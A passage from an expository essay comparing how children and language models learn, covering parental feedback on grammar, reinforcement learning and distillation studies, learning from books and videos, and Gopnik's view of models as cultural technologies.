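The arithmetic partly supports him. In the four-token example, the model gave "spoon" a probability of 0.15. If it instead had to guess a token, with a reward of 1 for "spoon" and 0 for anything else, the simplest reinforcement learning method would on average change all the scores in the same direction as next-token training, but only 0.15 times as much. This is because the model would guess "spoon" 15% of the time and learn nothing from its other guesses. In pretraining, it sees the right token every time. The difference is much larger at the start of training, when a model guessing at random from 250,000 tokens would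 need about 250,000 attempts to earn its first reward.

But in reinforcement learning, what the learner does usually changes the situation it faces next, whereas in pretraining the model's guess never does. Patel's description works only because it ends the episode before the guess can affect what comes next. A kart driver trained this way, put back on the expert's line after every turn of the wheel, would be the same as the cloned driver that kept falling off the track.

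Patel points out that ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness, because it gives the model feedback on its own attempts but very little of it. An episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the model learns from it only whether the outcome was good, which is at most one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. In pretraining, finding out that the next word was "spoon" gave the model about 2.7 bits, but about text it hadn't written.

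This objection doesn't refute his broader point that the two methods complement each other. But the claim about short horizons doesn't show that pretraining corrects the model's attempts, because the model doesn't make any during pretraining.

### How parents respond to grammatical mistakes

A child who spills rice in their lap can tell at once that something went wrong, but children get no such clear feedback on their grammar. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) examined transcripts of parents talking with three young children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, and found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether what the child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right."

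If parents rarely say that a sentence is wrong, it is unclear how children stop saying things like "I goed". Researchers in the 1980s found some subtler signals. For example, parents are somewhat more likely to ask "what?" or rephrase what the child said when the sentence is ungrammatical.

Gary Marcus, in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), replied that such signals are too weak for children to depend on. He calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from her parents' reactions that it was ungrammatical. No type of reaction, he added, is available to all children, at all ages and for all kinds of mistake, so children must have some internal way of dropping their errors.

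To see why the number is so high, suppose parents ask "what?" after 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 10% of grammatical ones. Hearing "what?" doubles the odds that the sentence was ungrammatical, but not hearing it lowers them by only a ninth. A child who started with even odds and kept repeating an ungrammatical sentence would need about a hundred repetitions, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1.

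Children don't repeat a sentence a hundred times, but they may say "goed" in a hundred different sentences, and they could combine the reactions to all of them. However, a child who hears "what?" can't tell from it which word was wrong, or whether she only mumbled. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Some replies can show a child which part of a sentence was wrong. If a girl says "I falled" and her father asks "You fell?", he keeps her meaning and changes only the part she got wrong. *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) looked for such replies in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's mistakes significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences. They did so at similar rates for mistakes in pronunciation, word forms, word choice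 and sentence structure, and more often with younger children, who made more mistakes.

The children responded to these replies by repeating the corrected part, saying "yeah" before going on, or objecting when the adult had misunderstood them. This shows that they noticed the corrections, but not that they spoke better afterwards.

There is some evidence that corrective replies help children learn grammar. Matthew Saxton (1997) taught children made-up irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Children were much more likely to learn the past tense when an adult used it in reply to their mistake than when they heard it before making one. The effect looks less consistent in ordinary conversation. Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005) followed twelve two-year-olds for twelve weeks and found that corrective replies were associated with later improvement for three of the thirteen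 kinds of error they examined.

Brown and Hanlon were right that parents rarely correct grammar outright, but they often correct it in passing. This probably helps children give up particular mistakes. It is much less clear that children need such correction to learn the grammar of their language, and no study of this kind could show that they do.

### Rewards modelled on parents

Parents give all these signals at once, so it is hard to tell which ones help. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, separated them by using small language models in place of children. They pretrained the models on transcripts of what adults said to children. From the same transcripts, they then trained a separate program for each kind of reaction to predict how an adult would react to a child's sentence. They used these predictions as the reward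 for the models' own sentences.

The table shows the estimated percentage-point change, compared with pretraining alone, in the chance that a sentence the model produced was grammatical.

| Reaction that earned a reward | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asking for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
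| Acknowledging ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 (not reliable) | +1.7 (not reliable) |
| Warmth ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Keeping to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Adults seem to reuse a child's sentence pattern more often when it is correct, so their replies unintentionally carry information about grammar. The drop in the last row is more surprising. Liu and colleagues suggest that reformulations may cause it. "You fell?" is very close in meaning to "I falled", so the program gives the reply a high score and the model is rewarded for the mistake. A child can compare the two sentences and see what changed, but the model receives only a single number, which doesn't show the correction.

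None of the rewards reliably improved the models' scores on two tests made of sentence pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, a version of BLiMP adapted to the language children hear. The method can work, though, because a model with an ideal reward, trained on labelled sentences from the same tests, did improve on them.

One explanation is that the models learned to stick to safe sentences. The grammatical sentences that Liu and colleagues list for the most successful reward include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". They accept that the models probably narrowed what they say to some extent, but point out that a learner who gives up a wrong form does this too. They also note that the grammar these tests cover overlaps only partly with the mistakes children often make. Still, if the models had learned much new grammar, the tests would probably have picked up some of it.

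Feedback on broader qualities of a text seems to help more. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model continue a fairy-tale opening 331,200 times. A larger model scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and the reward was these scores plus a bonus for length. A model pretrained on 90 million words and then trained this way told better stories than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. They conclude that a million words of interaction helped as much as 410 million more words of pretraining.

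That comparison is too generous, for two reasons:

- The larger model that gave the rewards also judged the result, so the small model may partly have learned its judge's tastes.
- A million words over 331,200 stories is about three words a story. The count therefore leaves out the stories themselves, which could run to 100 tokens each.

Most of the language test scores didn't change. The exception was keeping track of objects and characters, where the model with the most pretraining improved from 30.3% to 33.1%. This fits what the feedback was about, since a story that loses track of its characters isn't coherent. The model that had read only 20 million words wrote longer stories after its feedback but otherwise gained almost nothing.

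### Feedback or just another try

A learner who improves after being corrected may have used the correction, or may simply have benefited from another attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations using thirteen publicly downloadable models. A program checked each answer, and the model could try again after a wrong one, for up to ten attempts in total. Between attempts, the model received no comment, its own comment, or a comment from another model acting as its teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

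| Problems | No comment | Own comment | Best teacher's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Trying again without a comment accounted for a large part of the improvement. A model's comments on its own work added about 1 to 9 points, and comments from the best teacher added roughly 10 to 17. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results, so some of the teacher's advantage is probably luck.

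The choice of learner model made more difference than the choice of teacher model. Some models that did well on their first attempt made poor use of comments, and some weaker models overtook them. Most of the gain came early, with the first comment alone accounting for 31% to 58% of the total.

No model's weights changed in this experiment, so it measures how well a model uses correction within a conversation, not whether the correction has a lasting effect. The exchange also ended as soon as the checking program accepted an answer. Even the models that received no comments therefore got some correction, because they didn't have to decide when to stop.

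### Correction at full scale

Large models now get a lot of correction before release. In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it any worked examples. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote several answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program checked whether each final answer was right and in the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

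The model's score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to stop in the middle of a solution, write that something was wrong and start again. The cloned Mario player had no chance to learn this kind of recovery. The model's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to training on some demonstrations first.

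A single score for thousands of tokens doesn't show where a solution went wrong. On-policy distillation provides denser correction. A small model writes an answer, a stronger model computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the small model's probabilities towards the stronger model's. This is essentially DAgger for text, with the stronger model replacing the expert who can't be asked.

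The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. A model with eight billion parameters solved 55% of AIME problems after ordinary training on a larger model's answers. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to about 68%, and on-policy distillation raised it to about 74% with around a tenth of the computing time. However, on-policy distillation needs a teacher that is already better than the student, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. Some work from 2026 falls between the two, training models on conversations in which a teacher explains in words what went wrong.

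Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting ability is new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt or a few, but with enough attempts the versions that had only pretraining caught up and often solved more. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce occasionally. *ProRL* (2025), by a team at Nvidia, reports that after much longer reinforcement learning, a small model solved some kinds of puzzle that it had previously failed no matter how many attempts it had.

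### Byrnes's guess about each stage

Byrnes thinks that pretraining does nearly all the work, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he illustrates this with the chance that a model will answer a request for a difficult proof correctly. His figures are a guess, and he describes them as "somewhat-made-up":

- 10^−50 with random weights
- 0.1% after pretraining
- 1% after training on human or AI ratings
- 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

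In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10^47, and the two later stages together multiply it by 300. On the logarithmic scale Byrnes uses, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement, a little less than the 99% he gives. He adds that, as he understands it, post-training changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does.

A user would get the opposite impression from the same figures, because the model fails 999 times out of 1,000 after pretraining and succeeds nearly a third of the time at the end. Both descriptions are correct. The logarithmic one helps explain where the proof came from, since no amount of correction would find it in a model that produced random tokens, while the success rates show that pretraining alone is not enough.

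Yue and colleagues' results fit Byrnes's view that post-training mostly favours some patterns from pretraining over others. He expects this may stop being true with enough reinforcement learning, and the Nvidia result may be an early sign of this change.

### What correction is needed for

Pretraining does not correct the model's own attempts, however long the episode, but the later training of current assistants does. This difference from how children learn therefore matters mainly for claims about what models can learn from text alone.

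How much correction people need depends on what they are learning. Nobody learns to balance rice on a spoon without spilling some, and babies who can't hear their own babbling are late to produce proper syllables. Children seem to need correction less for grammar than for most other things they learn, since they learn it even though adults seldom correct it outright. This weakens the argument that language models can't have learned language properly because nobody corrected them during pretraining.

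Language models show a similar pattern. Rewards based on parents' reactions did not change their scores on grammar tests, but feedback on whether their answers were right greatly improved their mathematics. Correction has a larger and better established benefit than any other feature that text lacks, at least where a program can check the answer. There is much less evidence for subjects where nobody can check answers quickly, such as long-term medical advice.

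The claim that imitation is sufficient is weakened most, since copying an expert who never gets into trouble is a poor way to learn how to get out of it. The claim that imitation works as a first stage is strengthened. DeepSeek got a large benefit from adding correction after pretraining, while the storytelling model that had read too little got almost none. Patel notes that evolution worked in the opposite order, producing creatures that learn from reward and can then choose to imitate, whereas developers start with a pure imitator and add rewards afterwards. So far the reversed order hasn't stopped models from learning by correction. It is harder to say whether it limits how capable they can become, because no system that started from reward alone has yet become as broadly capable.

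## People who learn from books and recordings

Adults often learn from sources that can't answer or correct them. They read novels, follow repair videos and teach themselves languages from textbooks. These cases resemble pretraining much more than a toddler learning at dinner does, so a defender of pretraining could reasonably cite them. How much these examples support the defence depends on what the learner already knew, and on whether the learner tried things and saw the results as well as reading or watching.

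### New words from ordinary reading

Schoolchildren learn thousands of words a year, although surveys of American classrooms have found little direct teaching of vocabulary. Nagy, Herman and Anderson, in *Learning words from context* (1985), tested whether reading could account for the rest. They had 57 eighth-graders of average or better reading ability read about 1,000 words, either a spy story or a textbook passage about rivers. The students didn't know a vocabulary test would follow. Within about half an hour, interviewers began asking them what the 15 hardest words in each text meant, and the students then took a multiple-choice test on the same words. Every student answered questions about both texts, so the answers about the unread one showed what similar students already knew.

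The gains were small but reliable. Nagy and colleagues combined their results with those of a similar experiment by Jenkins, Stein and Wysocki. They estimated a 10% to 15% chance of learning an unknown word from one encounter, if learning means answering a hard multiple-choice question correctly, and a 5% to 11% chance of reaching a full adult understanding of it.

If each meeting had the same chance *p* of teaching the word, the chance of knowing it after *n* meetings would be:

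1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares this formula, with *p* set to 10%, to the multiple-choice results of Jenkins, Stein and Wysocki, whose fifth-graders met each word several times.

| Meetings with the word | Formula | Fifth-graders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 6 | 47% | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |

Later encounters with a word seem to teach less than early ones, but reading makes up for this by volume. Nagy and colleagues estimated that a child in the middle grades reads about a million words a year, of which 15,000 to 55,000 are unfamiliar. By the multiple-choice standard, the child would learn between 1,500 and 8,250 words a year from reading. Total vocabulary growth, by the estimates they preferred, is 2,000 to 3,600 words a year, so reading could account for all of it or less than half.

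This is the human case most like pretraining. The students only read, nobody corrected them, and they learned a little each time they met a word. But they had been talking with people for over a decade, and they already had at least a vague idea of what about half the hard words meant. Nagy and colleagues think it very likely that students who came to understand a word well had partly known it before. Many of the new words in a text also name familiar things, so someone who has had arguments needs only a hint to understand "altercation".

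### Ramanujan and a list of formulas

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is often cited as an example of how much one person can learn from one book. In 1903 he came across *A Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics* by George Shoobridge Carr, a private tutor. According to Cambridge University Press (2014), Carr wrote it to help students prepare for degree examinations such as those at Cambridge. The book lists 4,865 formulas in algebra, trigonometry, geometry and calculus. Its full title, as given in Hive's *A Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, includes the words "Abridged Demonstrations", although many accounts say that the book has no proofs.

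Ramanujan already knew a lot of mathematics. According to IMSc's *Carr's Book*, a page from a mathematics institute in Chennai, college students borrowed the *Synopsis* for him because he was solving their problems by shorter methods than their professors used. He had also worked out on his own Euler's theorems connecting the sine and cosine with the exponential function, and was very disappointed to learn that others had found them first.

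Rutgers' *Srinivasa Ramanujan* quotes P. V. Seshu Aiyar and R. Ramachandra Rao, who both knew Ramanujan, as saying that he set out to prove the formulas in Carr's book himself. Because he had no other books to help him, they wrote, "each solution was a piece of research". It is not known whether he proved all of the formulas.

Carr gave most of his formulas without the steps, so Ramanujan had to supply them. He could also check his work against the formulas, since a derivation that ended in Carr's formula was probably right. This is more like the later stage of DeepSeek's training than like pretraining. In that stage, the model wrote its own solutions and a program compared the final answers with the correct ones. Ramanujan could learn this way because he could already reach some of the answers.

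Working alone also had disadvantages. *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, his obituary for the London Mathematical Society, records that he failed his college examinations, the last in December 1906, and spent the next few years working independently and writing his results in notebooks. Editors later found many new results in the notebooks and many that were already well known. A teacher could have saved him some of the work on the known ones. Carr's other readers usually had tutors and didn't match Ramanujan's achievements, so his case is very weak evidence of how much an ordinary learner would get from a list like Carr's.

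### A javelin thrower and his videos

The Kenyan javelin thrower Julius Yego won the 2015 world championship with a throw of 92.72 metres, which made him the third-best thrower in history at the time. The popular version of his story is in the headline of The42's *Javelin gold medallist in Beijing learned how to throw from YouTube videos* (2015). Yego watched films of champions such as Andreas Thorkildsen and took notes on their technique and training.

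However, he could already throw. According to Scroll.in, he began with javelins he cut from tree branches, and in 2006 he set a national junior record in running shoes. He turned to the videos afterwards because Kenya had many running coaches but hardly any javelin coaches.

According to the Associated Press (2016), Yego would watch videos of the Czech champion Jan Železný and others at the internet café nearest his village, then go home and practise what he had seen. He trained alone and nearly gave up in 2008. He threw 75 metres in 2010 and won the All-Africa Games in 2011 with a national record. Before the 2012 Olympics he got the chance to train in Finland, so the 2015 throw didn't come from videos and solitary practice alone. In 2014, SPIKES, the magazine of the world athletics federation, still described him as having no regular coach on site and very little equipment.

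Films showed Yego nearly every step of a throw, while Carr's list didn't give Ramanujan that kind of detail. Yego still had to find the matching movements in his own body. His years of throwing must have helped him notice which details differed from his own technique. He could then change one thing at a time and measure how far the javelin went.

Both men are famous because they succeeded. Nobody writes articles about throwers who watched the same videos and got no better, so these stories show that people can learn this way, but not how often they do.

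### A laser that nobody could build from papers

The best-known failure involved learners who were trained scientists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. Collins, a sociologist, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

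Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another that already had one working, or had taken in someone who had worked there. Even after a visit, a first attempt often failed.

Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. The builders of working lasers didn't fully understand what made their lasers work, so they couldn't have written it all down. In an interview with Physics Today, he gave the example of the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode, which had to be short. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, but someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then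 be too long for the laser to work.

The builders could also be wrong about which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. He concluded that the knowledge was held by people with the skill and couldn't be passed on without them.

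There are several ways to challenge this conclusion, and Collins raised most of them himself:

- The papers weren't meant to teach. Some laboratories were competing with each other, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. A later article was much more detailed, down to the manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had already telephoned the authors to check the measurements.
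- Contact may only have been quicker. Collins accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser with no contact at all. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one version of it.
- The case was a favourable one for his argument. The device was new, so scientists hadn't picked up the necessary habits during their training, as they would have in an older field.
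- Some of the missing knowledge was unwritten but not unwritable. The problem with the capacitor takes one sentence to explain once somebody has noticed it.

Collins also made a stronger claim, that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to write down even in principle. His example is the letter *x* in algebra, which means the same in chalk and in ink but may mean something else as a capital. He argued that a list of every past use of *x* would be no guide to using it in future. Language models are a reason to doubt this, because they train on something like such a list and can use *x* correctly in new equations. Rules that nobody has stated can still produce regular patterns in what people write. But no amount of text could have supplied the length of a wire that no one thought worth mentioning.

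The physicists had plenty of background knowledge and could try as often as they liked, but they did worse than Yego, probably in part because of the kind of feedback they got. A javelin thrower can see that a change helped when the javelin lands a metre further, but a laser that doesn't fire gives no clue about which part is wrong. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when a model never succeeds at a task. Visiting a working laser got the physicists close enough to success that they could learn from their own attempts.

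### One grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published a test of how well a person and several language models could translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesia. Linguists had documented Kalamang only recently, so the models had seen almost none of it in training. The learners had to rely on a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The person did better than the models.

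The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them, and that each of the two test sets had only 50 short, easy examples. The book was also written to describe the language to linguists more than to teach it.

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped the models. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from its explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could process the whole book at once. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

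| What the model received | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The whole book did better than the examples alone in one direction of translation, but the researchers found that this advantage matched how many of the test sentences' words appeared in each version. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when they gave the examples in a cleaner format with word-by-word translations. The best use of the book for translating into Kalamang was to look up five examples similar to each word in the sentence, which took about 800 tokens and scored 38.9.

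Aycock and colleagues suggest that people learn this kind of task better from worked examples with explanations, so the two kinds of learner may use the same book differently. They call their support for this tentative, and it is, because nobody gave a person only half of the book. The models could also use grammar. When the task was to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words in the wrong order, the model did best with the examples and a list of the language's grammatical features from a linguistic database.

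Practice can make a model better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) took a small pretrained model and gave it dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for a range of little-documented languages. They trained one version on the correct translations and rewarded another for how closely its own translations matched the correct ones. They then tested both on five languages that neither had trained on, including Kalamang.

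The model trained by reward scored 35 on translation into Kalamang, compared with 29 for the model trained on correct translations and 26 for the original. The scoring method differs slightly from the one in the table. Across the five languages the averages were 27, 9 and 18, in the same order, so training on correct translations made the model worse overall at languages it hadn't seen. On the languages used in training, the model trained on correct translations did better, scoring 60 to the reward-trained model's 52. Šnajdr and colleagues conclude that training on correct translations taught the model particular languages, while trial and reward taught it to use the reference material. All these scores are low, and this was one small model, but the result suggests that a model can learn by acting how to learn from records, as a person does before opening a grammar book.

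### Whether the order matters

The people in these cases all had relevant experience before they turned to books or recordings. The eighth-graders had been having conversations for years, Yego had thrown home-made javelins, and the person who studied Kalamang already knew English. Nobody learns a first language from a grammar book, because the reader has to understand the language of the explanations.

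Language models first learn from text and only afterwards interact with people who respond to them. Patel says that, compared with evolution, "we're going the opposite way" with language models. The contrast also holds for an individual child, since babies act and get reactions long before they can learn much from a book.

One reason to think the order matters is that a record means more to somebody with relevant experience. Yego could see what was unusual about Železný's throw because he had thrown, and a go-between who had all the details of a laser wasn't much use if he had never built one. A model starts with no such experience, but it builds up background knowledge by reading far more text than any person could, and it can use what it learned from some pages to understand others. The students who read about rivers did this too, on a much smaller scale.

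A second reason, which Patel gives in setting out Sutton's position, is that learning from human text first makes models rely on human concepts, so a model trained on text from 1900 couldn't have come up with relativity. The claim about relativity is a guess, and it isn't clear how much it would show if it were right. Nearly all the physicists of 1900 failed to come up with it too, although they had learned by acting since birth, and Einstein had also read his predecessors.

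Patel defends imitation as a first stage. He says objecting to it is like telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will drink it cold. He also admits, "Maybe this won't work!"

There is a little evidence that learning passively before learning actively does no permanent harm. Jim, the hearing boy who got most of his English from television, improved within months once an adult came to talk with him, and the kittens that had only looked from a gondola caught up within two days of moving freely. But Jim was one child, and both he and the kittens began learning actively early in life.

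The order would matter less if early interaction weren't an especially efficient way to learn. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen grants that a learner who chooses what to learn next could in theory need far less data than one who takes whatever comes, but he doubts that children choose well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game almost at random, while an adult would learn it much faster. He may be underestimating them, since a child could notice something new on the twentieth viewing. Even if interaction isn't especially efficient, it could also give a child goals and a reason to want what is in the book.

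The success of pretrained models disproves the strong claim that a learner must interact before it can learn anything useful from text. It is harder to rule out that learning from text first limits what a model can eventually do. A good test would give the same system the same text and the same experience in both orders, but nobody can yet run it for broad abilities, because a system that starts by acting at random makes almost no progress with language.

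The question could also become less important if systems learned continuously while they worked, as animals do, and so needed no separate training stage. Patel describes this as Sutton's hope, but adds that, from what he hears, simply training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well in practice.

For now, the human cases give more support to the claim that records can pass on skills than to the claim that learning can start with them. Books and films pass on skills to people who can practise them, unless the record leaves out something that practice can't easily reveal. But none of these people learned from a static record first, so evidence that this order works has to come from language models.

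## Cultural learner or cultural record

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, thinks it is a mistake to compare a language model with a child, because the comparison treats the model as a learner. In her view, a model is more like a collection of books than like a child.

### Models as libraries

Gopnik and three colleagues from other fields set out this view in the journal *Science*. In outline, the argument of Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, runs like this:

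1. People pass on what they know through something outside the mind, such as speech, writing or a demonstration. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how this passing-on works. Printing did so, and so did internet search.
2. Such technologies are useful only because people find things out. People perceive a changing world, act on it, form ideas about it and revise them. A printing press does none of this.
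3. A large language model can summarise the text it has read, recombine it and change its style, but its material comes from people.
4. The model has no conception of truth and falsity, so made-up answers are a lasting problem, although developers can reduce them.
5. A model is therefore a new kind of library, and making it larger won't turn it into an intelligent individual.

Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets. A price condenses what many producers and buyers know into one number, which is useful even though it leaves out most of the detail. A model condenses text in a similar way. On this view, a chatbot's apparent personality is a useful fiction, like Peter Rabbit's, and someone who asks the chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

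Farrell and colleagues don't mean this as a put-down, since they credit print with a part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They can also accept the transmission claim in full, because libraries exist to pass on what others know. They deny only that a model also finds things out for itself, as a child does.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what a model can do from what it learned from. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could reveal patterns in human knowledge that no single person can see. If a model showed that researchers in two fields had solved the same problem without realizing it, people would learn something new, even though both solutions came from people.

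The article is also weak on post-training, which it treats as one more way of drawing on people because tens of thousands of workers rate what models write. This is fair for ratings, but it fits poorly with DeepSeek's use of automatically checked answers. That work became public in January 2025, only two months before the article appeared, so it may have been hard to take into account. A year later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and Shalizi, still calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It mentions post-training only in a phrase, as something that makes models seem more natural and handle more complex tasks.

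Neither text rules out a machine that finds things out. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't, since human brains do, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Gopnik's group had already turned the idea into experiments. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reasoned that if a model trained on text has an ability, a learner can get that ability from other people's words alone, while an ability the model lacks may require contact with the world.

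They use "imitation" broadly, for any answer that stays within what people already know, such as working out from reaching a shelf with a short ladder that a taller one reaches a higher shelf. They use "innovation" for going beyond this, as when someone without a compass draws a circle by tracing the bottom of a teapot.

The experiment used problems of this second kind. Participants had to pick one of three objects to do the job of a missing tool. To draw the circle, they could choose a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a round-bottomed teapot, or a stove. They also had to say which object went best with the usual tool, which in this case was the ruler.

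The participants were 30 adults and 42 children aged three to seven. The models received the same text as the people and answered each question six times, once for each possible order of the objects. Choosing at random would score 33%.

| Who answered | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
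| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model was worse at finding a substitute than a match, while the adults were better at finding a substitute. The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, did far worse than chance at this, so it must have chosen the wrong objects fairly consistently.

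These models date from 2022 and 2023, when scores were changing fast. The three OpenAI models came out within about four months of each other and scored 9%, 59% and 76% on the substitutes. Going by the standard errors, chance could explain the gap between GPT-4 and the children, but not between GPT-4 and the adults. GPT-4 was also trained on images and human ratings, and Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether either had helped.

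Newer models still have trouble with a harder version of the problem. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 tasks built from a database of about 4,000 objects, their parts and what each part can do. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The ten models tested could often name a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when the answer also had to include the right part or property. Models in the GPT-5 family, which reason well in general, found fewer unusual uses than Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model.

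This test is much stricter than the teapot test, where a child only had to point. The database also came from an automatic process, so a model could lose marks for a sensible idea that the database lacks. The scores alone don't show how well people would do.

### Working out what makes a machine light up

The problem with the teapot test is that somebody may have written about tracing round a teapot. Gopnik's other test uses a made-up device, the blicket detector, which lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on it. Some detectors need only one blicket, while others need a combination.

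Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which children freely explored a simulated machine. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks, called blickets, made the machine go, and used them to start it. The researchers then described the children's tests in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked how the machine worked. The models didn't infer the right kind of rule, though the article gives no scores. Two reinforcement learning programs, which could act on the machine, also did far worse than the children, so acting was not enough by itself.

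Some models cited the group's own published articles on blickets as the source of their answers. Once a test is on the web, it may be in a model's training data and so no longer new to the model.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let adults and newer models run their own tests. There were four objects, two of which were nexioms. Any of the 16 possible sets of objects could have been the nexioms, and the machine could need either one of them or all of them, which makes 32 explanations. The second kind of machine is harder to figure out:

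- If one nexiom is enough, the learner can put a single object on the machine and see it light up. This leaves 9 explanations: the 8 sets that include the object, with one nexiom enough, and the case where it is the only nexiom and all are needed.
- If both nexioms are needed, no single object ever lights the machine. The first success comes with at least two objects on it, and a success with exactly two leaves 15 explanations.

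The table gives the share of trials in which the learner got both the objects and the rule right.

| Who explored | One nexiom is enough | All nexioms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded on the harder machine, it used about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally stay below the top humans on this machine, but they define the top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. They ran only 24 model trials per rule, using six arrangements of the objects four times each, and they tested no children.

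The results for people give Gopnik's side better support. On the harder machine, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded. People learned less from a record of someone else's experiments than from running their own, and the record seems to have confused those who had a different question in mind.

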